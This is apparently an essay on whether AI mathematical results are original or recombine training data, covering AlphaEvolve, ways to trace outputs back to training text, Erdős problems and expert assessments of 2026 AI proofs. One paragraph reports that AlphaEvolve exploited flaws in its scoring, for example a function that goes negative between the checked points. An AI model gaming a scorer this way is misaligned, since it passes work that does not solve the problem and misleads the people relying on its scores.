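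Keeping partial successes can save many attempts. Suppose a good program needs six improvements, and the model proposes each one once in 100 attempts. It would write a program with all six about once in a trillion attempts. If each improvement raises the score by itself, a search that keeps the best program and varies it needs only about 600 attempts. This advantage disappears if the improvements help only in combination. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled on problems that did not allow gradual progress.

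AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems and improved on it in several. One problem is to find small Kakeya sets, which are sets that contain a line in every direction. The sets lie in a three-dimensional grid with p positions along each side, where lines wrap around at the edges. For every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set of at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, or 53 of the 125 points when p is 5. This slightly improved the previous bound. In four dimensions, its construction was largely the same as a published one. The researchers had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, but its language model may have learned about it in pretraining.

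The language model contributes much of the novelty, and elaborate methods for selecting among its programs often add little. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an openly available system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used models from the same family. Asking the model for many independent programs and keeping the best one matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Showing the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, regardless of score, matched or beat it on six. The models' training data ended months before AlphaEvolve's release, so they could not have memorized its results.

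A more powerful model can also find solutions that a cheaper one can't. Georgiev and colleagues report that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one to solve an easier problem, but could not find the most elaborate constructions on a harder one. On the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593, while none of the $20 methods got past 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance, so this gap does not show how much its selection process contributed.

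Much of what the search adds is small adjustments. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems, including ShinkaEvolve. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's basic structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30 per cent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

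To separate the effect of a program's structure from that of its numerical settings, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only the settings, using a standard optimizer with 24 trials. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best program from the whole run. On these problems, the run had already found a good enough structure by then, and later rounds achieved little that ordinary tuning could not. They also revisited 36 breakthroughs and gave a language model the same prompt ten times for each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically recovered about 76 per cent of the original score, so the gains did not depend entirely on one lucky proposal.

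People contribute through how they set up the problem. On one problem about functions, every method that Gideoni and colleagues tested improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem to allow a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482 on the same budget. On the circle problem, ShinkaEvolve found its best result in all three runs with expert hints but in only one of three without them.

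A hint can help even if it doesn't suggest a method. On one problem, Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve only how small a set was possible, and it then found much smaller sets than before. They say preparation usually takes a few hours per problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts spending many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

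Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas when people have not had time to look for it, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. By this account, its discoveries recombine existing ideas, though some of the combinations were new to mathematics. Their conclusion applies to a 2025 system, not to the models behind the mathematical results of 2026.

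A high score verifies one of these discoveries only if the scorer tests the problem's actual condition. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem. For example, a problem may require a function that is never negative, while the scorer checks only a finite number of points. A program can then raise its score with a function that falls below zero between those points.

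## Tracing model outputs back to training text

Georgiev and colleagues relied on their own knowledge of mathematics when they judged that AlphaEvolve combines standard ideas. Researchers can also test such a claim by searching the training data for an output's sources. The results are mainly evidence about recombination, and they depend on the size of the parts a method can detect. Text matching finds strings of words that an output shares with the training data. Reconstruction measures how much of a text someone could assemble from existing snippets. Influence functions estimate how much each training document changed the probability of an output, even if the two share no words.

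### Copied strings

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) measures copying with *n*-grams, runs of n consecutive tokens (words or word fragments). The n-novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that occur nowhere in the training data. In the paper's example, each letter is a token, the training data are "hello" and "world", and a model writes "lloyd". Only one of the five letters is new (y), but two of the four pairs are new (oy and yd), as are two of the three triples and both strings of four. Any text looks more novel as n grows, so a novelty figure means little without the value of n and a baseline.

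The researchers studied the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public collection of 334 billion tokens. They first compared the models' writing with documents that the Pile's creators had kept out of training. But a quarter of those documents shared a string of 50 tokens with the training data, which suggests that the collection contains many duplicates, so the researchers switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete. In the largest model's writing, 93 per cent of 10-token strings did not appear in the Pile, compared with 98 per cent in the human texts. The model therefore repeated strings of that length more than three times as often as people did. Many of the copied strings were software licenses and standard computer code, some of which occurred tens of thousands of times in the Pile.

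Larger models copied more than smaller ones, but the method of choosing words had an even larger effect. When the researchers sampled more heavily from the largest model's most probable words, the share of new 10-token strings fell from 93 to about 70 per cent.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a public tool that does this kind of search for individual answers. It uses an index of all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so finding a string is like looking up a word in a dictionary. OLMoTrace finds the longest strings in an answer that match the training data, keeps those least likely to occur by chance, and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length.

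In one example, the model correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME. One line of its solution, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appeared word for word in a training document. But this is the usual way to write this textbook calculation, so the model might have written the same line without seeing that document. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the output.

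### The same idea in different words

Suppose the training data contain this sentence about prime numbers:

*Multiply any finite set of primes together and add one, and none of those primes divides the result.*

A model then writes:

*However many prime numbers you list, their product plus 1 has a prime factor missing from your list.*

Both sentences express Euclid's argument that there are infinitely many primes, but they share no words, so text matching cannot connect them. If the model instead wrote "Multiply any finite set of primes together and add one, and the result is prime," text matching would identify the source, because the first 11 of the 15 words match the training sentence exactly. But the claim is new, and it is false because 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031 = 59 × 509.

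*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured a similar problem in code. Changing "total = price * quantity" to "t = p * q" leaves the calculation the same, but each new name interrupts a matching string. When variables were renamed in passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top. Only short fragments still matched, and these also occurred in many other documents.

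Researchers can also search by meaning. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) converted passages into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar, then found the training passage closest to each output. They divided the similarity between the two by the typical similarity for human writing outside the training data. A ratio of 1 means the output is about as close to the training data as that human writing is, and a higher ratio means it is closer.

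They applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, small models with public training data. When the models continued human documents, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly higher. The models also reused content over longer passages than text matching had detected. But this method looks only for the single closest passage, so an output that joins ideas from two training passages may count as novel.

A low score can also reflect a mistake. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, a SmolLM2 base model said it is not harmful and scored 4.88. A version trained to follow instructions warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51. The evaluation counted both answers as correct, although the reference answer was that gum passes through the digestive system.

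### Assembling a text from web snippets

*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) proposed the Creativity Index, which measures how hard it is to assemble a text from snippets on the web. The index is the share of words in the text that no matching snippet of length L or more covers, summed over a range of values of L.

For example, suppose the first six words of a ten-word sentence appear together on a web page, and the sentence has no other match of five words or more. When L is 5 or 6, the snippet covers six words, so the uncovered share is 0.4. When L is 7, the snippet is too short to count, so the uncovered share is 1. The index over these three lengths is 0.4 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.8, out of a possible 3.

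Lu and colleagues searched 900 million web documents for text matching the work of five language models and of published novelists, poets and speakers. Their creativity index, which rises as less of a text matches the documents, was 66 per cent higher on average for the human writers. In fiction, the difference was 52 per cent when only exact matches counted and 103 per cent when close paraphrases counted too. The researchers liken language models to DJs who remix existing tracks, and skilled writers to composers.

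The human texts show how much overlap to expect without copying. With close paraphrases included and a minimum match length of five words, the 50 best-matching documents covered about 67 per cent of the words in the models' fiction and about 43 per cent of those in the human fiction. The researchers had removed copies and quotations of the human texts from the web documents, so most of that 43 per cent probably comes from common phrases. Only the models' additional overlap is evidence that they recombine more than people do. Lu and colleagues did not show that the models produced their texts from the matching snippets, unlike Kamb and Ganguli, who predicted individual images from training patches.

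The index also measures wording, not ideas. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found that texts with original ideas did not necessarily contain more unusual strings. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), Saakyan, Kim and colleagues asked expert writers to judge expressions from human and AI texts. About 91 per cent of the expressions in the top quarter by n-gram novelty did not strike the writers as creative. Unusual phrasing therefore does not show that a text contains a new idea, which can appear even in a proof written entirely in stock phrases.

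### Estimating the influence of a document

The direct way to find out whether a document affected an output is to remove it from the training data, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Doing this for millions of documents takes too much computation, so researchers estimate the result with an influence function.

Let L(x) be the model's loss on a text x, which is lower the more probable the model considers x. For a training document z and an output q,

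influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on the document z changes as each of the model's parameters changes, and ∇L(q) does the same for the output q. The matrix H measures how sharply the average loss on all the training data curves, and so how much that loss rises when the parameters move from their trained values. A document has a large positive influence if the parameter changes that make it more probable also make the output more probable. Dividing the influence by the number of training documents gives the estimated rise in the loss on q if z is removed.

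A model with one parameter shows how the estimate works. It predicts the same number every time, and its loss is half the squared error. Trained on 1, 2, 3 and 10, it learns to predict their average, 4. For the example 10, the slope of the loss is 4 − 10 = −6, and H is 1. The estimated change in the parameter from removing this example is −6/4 = −1.5. The true change is −2, because the average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

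In this model the error shrinks as the number of examples grows, but other errors arise with language models. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to use a rough approximation. The basic formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop before then.

### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare how models answer factual questions with how they reason. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They took 5 million documents of 512 tokens each from the pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, and ranked them by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions, such as the height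 of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions asked for simple arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution of a linear equation.

For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents included the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions but only 7.4 per cent of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain documents with the result of a reasoning step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but these documents did not rank among the top 500.

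For the slope questions, many of the influential documents explained how to calculate a slope, which for the line through (1, 2) and (4, 11) is (11 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 3. Documents that gave the general formula, or computer code for it, ranked among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope answer also tended to influence the others, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. This shared influence largely disappeared for control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning.

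Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models applied procedures they had learned from many documents instead of retrieving answers. This is still recombination, because the method was in the training data and only the numbers were new. But it is much more useful than joining copied phrases, since the slope formula works for any two points not on a vertical line. The experiment did not test whether a model can find a method that is absent from its training data.

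The researchers acknowledge that they examined only a sample of the pretraining data. If the models had retrieved their answers from a few rare documents, the sample would probably have missed those documents. They consider such retrieval unlikely for arithmetic this simple. They also left out the data from fine-tuning, the later training that taught the models to follow instructions.

Other tests give mixed results on how far to trust influence rankings. When Ruis and colleagues removed influential documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data and retrained it, its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. But Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. One reason they give is that a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily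 correspond to a change in its behavior.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence rankings by training small models with and without particular sentences. In one experiment, they removed the Wikipedia sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, along with some that mentioned only one. Accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia covered well fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent, so the model did not need those sentences for most of its correct answers. For the facts that only the model with the full data had learned, 19 per cent of the ten most influential sentences for each fact mentioned both halves and 66 per cent mentioned only one. Influence rankings can therefore find relevant text but miss the sentences that state the answer, so the high rank of the slope formulas in Ruis and colleagues' experiment is better evidence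 than the absence of answers.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that influence functions may miss the combined effect of sentences that provide the same evidence. If 1,000 documents explain how to calculate a slope, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, but removing all 1,000 might leave the model unable to do it. Likewise, a model could learn a standard method of proof entirely from its training data without any single document having much influence.

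In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) estimate which training examples influenced a generated text. They adjust the model slightly toward or away from that text, then measure how its loss on each training example changes. They still describe finding the data that most influenced an output as a fundamental open problem.

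### Erdős problems with forgotten solutions

The strongest models' training data is unpublished, so outsiders cannot search it or calculate its influence on a model's outputs. Lu and colleagues point out that a closed model may seem more original than it is when researchers can compare its writing only with public text. To check whether a mathematical result is new, people usually search the published literature, but an episode in October 2025 showed how easily they can miss an existing solution.

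Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists many of the thousands of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and marks them as open or solved. On October 12, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten problems listed as open and partial progress on 11 more. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, didn't mention that the solutions already existed when he wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. He later deleted the post, The Decoder reported.

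Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". In the reply quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), he explained that "open" on his website means only that he does not know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had searched the internet, as its users had asked, and found existing proofs in papers that Bloom had missed.

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) shows why these papers were hard to find. The paper that solves problem 515 proves a more general result in different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. A brief comment between two theorems solves problem 1043, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. Searching for the wording of either problem would probably have failed, just as text matching failed to connect the two sentences about primes.

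The same collection describes a case where GPT-5 did present a known proof as its own. Two researchers, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked it a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it gave an elegant proof of one half of the answer, and they found the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof matched his exactly. When they asked GPT-5 Pro again in a new conversation, it named Alon's paper. The researchers believe that GPT-5 had reproduced the proof without recognizing its source. It could also have found the proof independently, and only access to its training data could help settle which happened.

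Later claims ran into the same difficulty. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto posted what he believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution to an unsolved Erdős problem, number 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026). *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Le, Luong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search through 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. Of the 13 problems the team addressed, eight already had published solutions.

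*From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists about 80 cases in which AI worked on an Erdős problem without significant human help and nobody knew of comparable literature beforehand. In about 30 per cent of them, someone later found such literature. The true share may be higher, because people may still find such literature for the rest.

Language models can make the searches more thorough. Bloom and others have posted unsuccessful searches, which are some evidence that no solution exists in print. These searches can still miss solutions. The organizers of First Proof, a set of research problems for testing AI, had used language models to check that no answers were available, but Scientific American reported that an online solution to one problem soon surfaced.

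Even a successful search may not settle how new a result is. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a solution to problem 728, and nobody found an earlier one. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, called it a milestone but noted that people had found similar results with similar proofs. Experts would have to compare the arguments to judge how much the new proof adds.

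## What experts find in AI-produced mathematical proofs

A specialist can often tell which parts of a proof come from earlier papers, even if it shares no wording with them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results from an internal model. Mathematicians' judgments of these proofs are evidence of how much they recombine earlier work, but only as far as the mathematicians understand them, and they still understand most of them only slightly.

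### The October 2026 release

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. According to OpenAI, the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples and most of the others are general proofs, so the results did not come mainly from a search for unusual objects, which is the method AlphaEvolve uses.

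About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. OpenAI cautioned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to OpenAI's account in Dent (2026), *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If these accounts are right, no mathematician steered the model from step to step, and most of the ideas in the proofs came from the model or its training data. The prompts could still have suggested methods or given other hints. OpenAI published only ten of them, with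 summaries of the model's reasoning on those ten problems.

The model's success rate was about 9 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in an earlier OpenAI announcement, so the rate probably depends heavily on the choice of problems and the amount of computation allowed. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), complained that OpenAI had not explained how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed. Readers can roughly estimate the failure rate from the total of about 4,000, but they cannot tell from it which problems the model failed to solve.

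Those missing failures limit what we can learn about recombination from the successes. Suppose that 360 of the 372 solved problems needed only known methods and 12 needed a new one. If known methods were enough for 400 of the 4,000 problems, the model solved 90 per cent of those and 0.3 per cent of the rest. If known methods were enough for 3,000, it solved 12 per cent of those and 1.2 per cent of the rest, so the need for a new method made far less difference. Experts who read only the successes would see the same 372 proofs in both cases.

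A problem's absence from the list is also weak evidence that AI could not solve it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the list to include a conjecture about quantum computing that he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009, and he assumed that OpenAI had tried it. A month later, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced that it had proved the conjecture using an internal Claude model and its own software, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*.

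### A new code in the Unique Games proof

In a unique game, each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of either determines the value of the other. For example, the values might be the numbers 0 to 6, and one constraint might require y to be x + 3, counting from 0 again after 6. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find by trying each of the seven values for one variable and following the constraints to all the others.

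This method breaks down if even a few constraints have to fail, because an error at one of them spreads to every variable after it. For such cases, Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture implies, for instance, that when the variables can take enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies 99 per cent of the constraints from games in which none satisfies more than 1 per cent. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody expects an efficient method. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that if the conjecture holds, many practical optimization problems are also NP-hard to solve even slightly better than a standard approximation method does.

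Hardness proofs in this area often replace a variable with a table of bits that encodes its value, and then test the table by reading a few of its entries. The best-known encoding is the long code. If the variable has three possible values, you list all eight three-bit strings from 000 to 111 and encode the value 2 as the second bit of each string, which gives 00110011. A noise test picks a string at random, flips each of its bits with a small probability to get a second string, and checks whether the table has the same entry for both.

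If each bit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping, a correct table fails this test 1 per cent of the time, because only one bit of the string matters. A table that records the majority of a very large number of bits encodes no single value and fails about 6 per cent of the time, so the test can be used to identify proper encodings. But the long code needs about a million bits for 20 possible values, so researchers also developed a "short code" that keeps only some of the entries.

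The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked toward a proof of the conjecture for many years. On the evening of the release, in messages that Aaronson published, she told him that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test." She described the code as a recursive construction, different from both the long code and the short code. By her account, the proof used a new code within the old plan of combining a code with a noise test.

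Moshkovitz would probably have recognized a code from her own field. But she was reacting within hours to a paper she found impossible to read without AI help, and she used OpenAI's Astra model to assemble some of its main claims. The paper also relied on earlier work without explaining how it avoided known impossibility results. She found many of its citations irrelevant, so they are a poor guide to where its ideas came from. She still suspects that a more natural code, based on half-spaces, could also prove the conjecture, in which case the strange code was not necessary.

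Human researchers were making progress on the same conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result after hearing rumors of OpenAI's proof.

### Old methods in the quasi-Riemann proof

Number theorists have examined one of the October proofs much more closely. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. According to the Riemann hypothesis, they all lie on the line down the middle, where the real part is 1/2. Earlier mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin region at the edge of the strip, and that region narrows higher up.

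The AI proof is 199 pages long and shows that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the middle line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, which rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. This implies that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, the error is at most about 10²¹, compared with about 1.8 × 10²² primes. The full Riemann hypothesis would reduce this bound to about 10¹².

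Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Mathematicians had long expected such a result to require a new concept. The proof relies partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had pioneered. Both have worked through the argument, and they are the people best placed to recognize the older techniques, so this is the best expert evidence about any of the October proofs.

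Leech and colleagues reach a similar view from the paper itself, which presents its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. They quote the verdict "nothing much", with a question mark, on its originality. But even if the proof contains no new concept, it contains at least one new tool. They mention that the paper proves a new sieve, which is used to estimate how many numbers remain after removing the multiples of various primes.

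The result surprised specialists more than the methods did. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis. His comment shows that experts had underestimated what the known methods could prove, so their feeling that a problem "needs a new idea" is unreliable evidence that its solution contains one.

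OpenAI's usual procedure did not produce this proof, so it may have taken far more than three hours of computation. The proof therefore gives little evidence of how the model found the other results.

### One device in two distant problems

Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, recognized one of his own techniques in the solutions to problems 207 and 335 on OpenAI's list. The technique replaces a manifold (here, a smooth space of any number of dimensions) with an object made of infinitely many layers. It comes from ergodic theory, which studies how a space mixes when a transformation acts on it repeatedly.

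A simple example of this kind of construction starts with a circle. You unroll the circle into an infinite line and attach a second circle to each point of the line as an extra coordinate. You then roll the line back up so that each trip round the original circle also rotates the second circle by a fixed angle. The result is a torus, the surface of a ring. If the angle is an irrational fraction of a full turn, the path of a point that travels round the original circle never closes up, and the torus consists of infinitely many such endless paths. Each path looks like the unrolled circle, so a mathematician can cut it into pieces much longer than the original circle while still working in a space of finite size.

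Sauer had used the technique in a paper with Sabine Braun on the curvature of spaces, and Hannah Alpert later extended that work. OpenAI's solutions cite both papers, although Sauer considers the problem they solve completely different from the one he and Braun studied. The technique was already in print, so the new part was seeing that it would work on this problem, but Sauer still called the solutions "deeply creative."

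He says it is common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they reuse, and his own success came from using this one in unexpected places. By that standard, the model worked the way he does, with a trick it could have learned from his papers.

### Short human proofs against the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula such as

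(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d).

A formula can have many more variables and brackets, but each bracket contains three terms. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps for n variables. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that the time any algorithm needs must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Researchers then used this Exponential Time Hypothesis to derive lower bounds on the time many other problems require.

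In late October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, with a version in Lean. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the new algorithm's running time. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The O stands for an unspecified constant. If that constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is n for 65,536 variables, 0.75n for 2⁶⁴ variables, and 0.5n for 2²⁵⁶. As n grows, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive constant c, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. But the improvement appears only for formulas far too long to write down. The algorithm also gives nothing new for some other problems, such as the traveling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

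Impagliazzo, Paturi and their colleague Ryan Williams agreed to work with OpenAI to verify and study the proof. Other researchers have produced simpler proofs, which offer indirect evidence about how much new mathematics the result needed. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simplified proofs within days. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes Mazor and Pass as saying that the main ideas behind their constructions are their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalize them.

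The result has an elementary proof of 18 pages, so it probably did not need a deep new theory. The original discovery may still have been hard, because Mazor and Pass already knew that the hypothesis was false when they found this proof. Before October, researchers had good reason to derive consequences from the hypothesis, and perhaps few looked hard for an algorithm that would refute it. If so, the model's main contribution may have been to search for one after people had stopped looking. We also cannot infer what the model's own proof contains from the later one, since two proofs of the same theorem can use very different ideas.

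### Proofs without an expert account

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he published 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several proof checkers the next day. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that his attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop." Reading it at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years.

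Nobody can yet tell whether the ideas in this proof are new. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, thinks it almost certainly contains new techniques or new connections between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where they are. That guess is reasonable for a problem that had gone unsolved for 167 years. But the quasi-Riemann proof was also expected to need a new concept and did not, and many of the 17 million lines could be routine.

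In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates writes that he thinks the proof may be mathematics' Move 37. The two events may be equally momentous, but we know much more about the move in Go. AlphaGo's developers had an estimate of how likely a human was to play it, and professionals could study its effect on the rest of the game. Mathematicians have no such estimate for the proof and do not yet know which of its steps are important.

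De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the AI results are not proofs, because a proof must be intelligible and give people insight. Their definition does not affect whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it identifies a gap in the evidence about originality. An idea that exists only somewhere in 17 million lines of code cannot influence other mathematicians or be compared with earlier ideas until someone extracts it.

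The December results on four-dimensional spheres are more readable but very recent. In six papers dated December 4, OpenAI's model constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be deformed continuously, but not smoothly, into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. Topologists usually show that two spaces differ in this way by calculating an invariant, a quantity that smoothly equivalent spaces must share, and finding that it differs. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) identifies two routes in the papers, one using Khovanov homology and the other using nonabelian monopoles.

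Humans invented both sets of tools. Mikhail Khovanov introduced his homology around 2000 as an invariant of knots, and monopoles entered topology from physics in the 1990s. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, describes how the model used them. One paper builds surfaces from pairs of parallel tori with opposite orientations, then shows that these surfaces are independent of each other under an invariant based on Khovanov homology. The Lean proof relies on counting monopoles instead. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof establishes that an exotic sphere exists, while the claim that there are infinitely many rests on the papers.

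According to this description, the invariants were largely available already, and the new work was constructing the spheres and making the calculations succeed. Specialists will have to check whether the constructions also closely resemble ones already in the literature. The papers total about 465 pages, so this will take more than a few days.

### The level at which to count the parts

Every Lean proof is built from a small set of logical rules, and descriptions of these rules were certainly in the models' training data. At that level, every formal proof recombines known parts, whether a person or an AI wrote it, so we can't infer anything about the limits of AI from this.

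If the parts are lemmas, the intermediate results used to prove a theorem, the claim is nearly always false. A proof of an open problem usually includes statements that nobody had proved before, if only because they concern objects defined for that proof. The 199-page quasi-Riemann proof, for example, almost certainly contains lemmas that had not already appeared in print.

The claim becomes interesting when the parts are techniques or concepts. A technique is a reusable method of argument, such as a noise test or Sauer's layered spaces. A concept is an idea mathematicians use to state their problems and methods, such as a prime number or a manifold. A proof can introduce a new technique without any new concepts, as the quasi-Riemann proof seems to have done with its sieve.

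Even then, whether a part counts as new depends on how generally one describes it. Sieves go back to ancient Greece and codes with noise tests are decades old, but this particular sieve and the recursive code in the Unique Games proof are new. People can therefore argue for or against novelty by choosing a narrower or broader description.

A more useful test is whether a specialist could rebuild the proof from a list of its known parts. Sauer might manage this for problems 207 and 335 if told that his technique applied, although he would still have to work out how. Moshkovitz presumably could not rebuild the Unique Games proof from the words "code" and "noise test", because she had known about both for years without finding it. The test also shows how much of the difficulty lay in choosing the parts. If a field had 10,000 techniques and a proof combined five of them, there would be about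 8 × 10¹⁷ possible selections. Experienced mathematicians can dismiss most of these immediately, but they may dismiss the correct one too.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. *Exploratory* creativity finds new possibilities within an established way of thinking, as a composer does when writing a new fugue. *Transformational* creativity changes the way of thinking itself, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Sun and colleagues adapted these categories for the three kinds of problem in OMEGA.

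The table applies the scale to some of the AI proofs and to three famous human achievements. The categories are judgments, and the ones for the AI proofs rely on the early expert accounts above.

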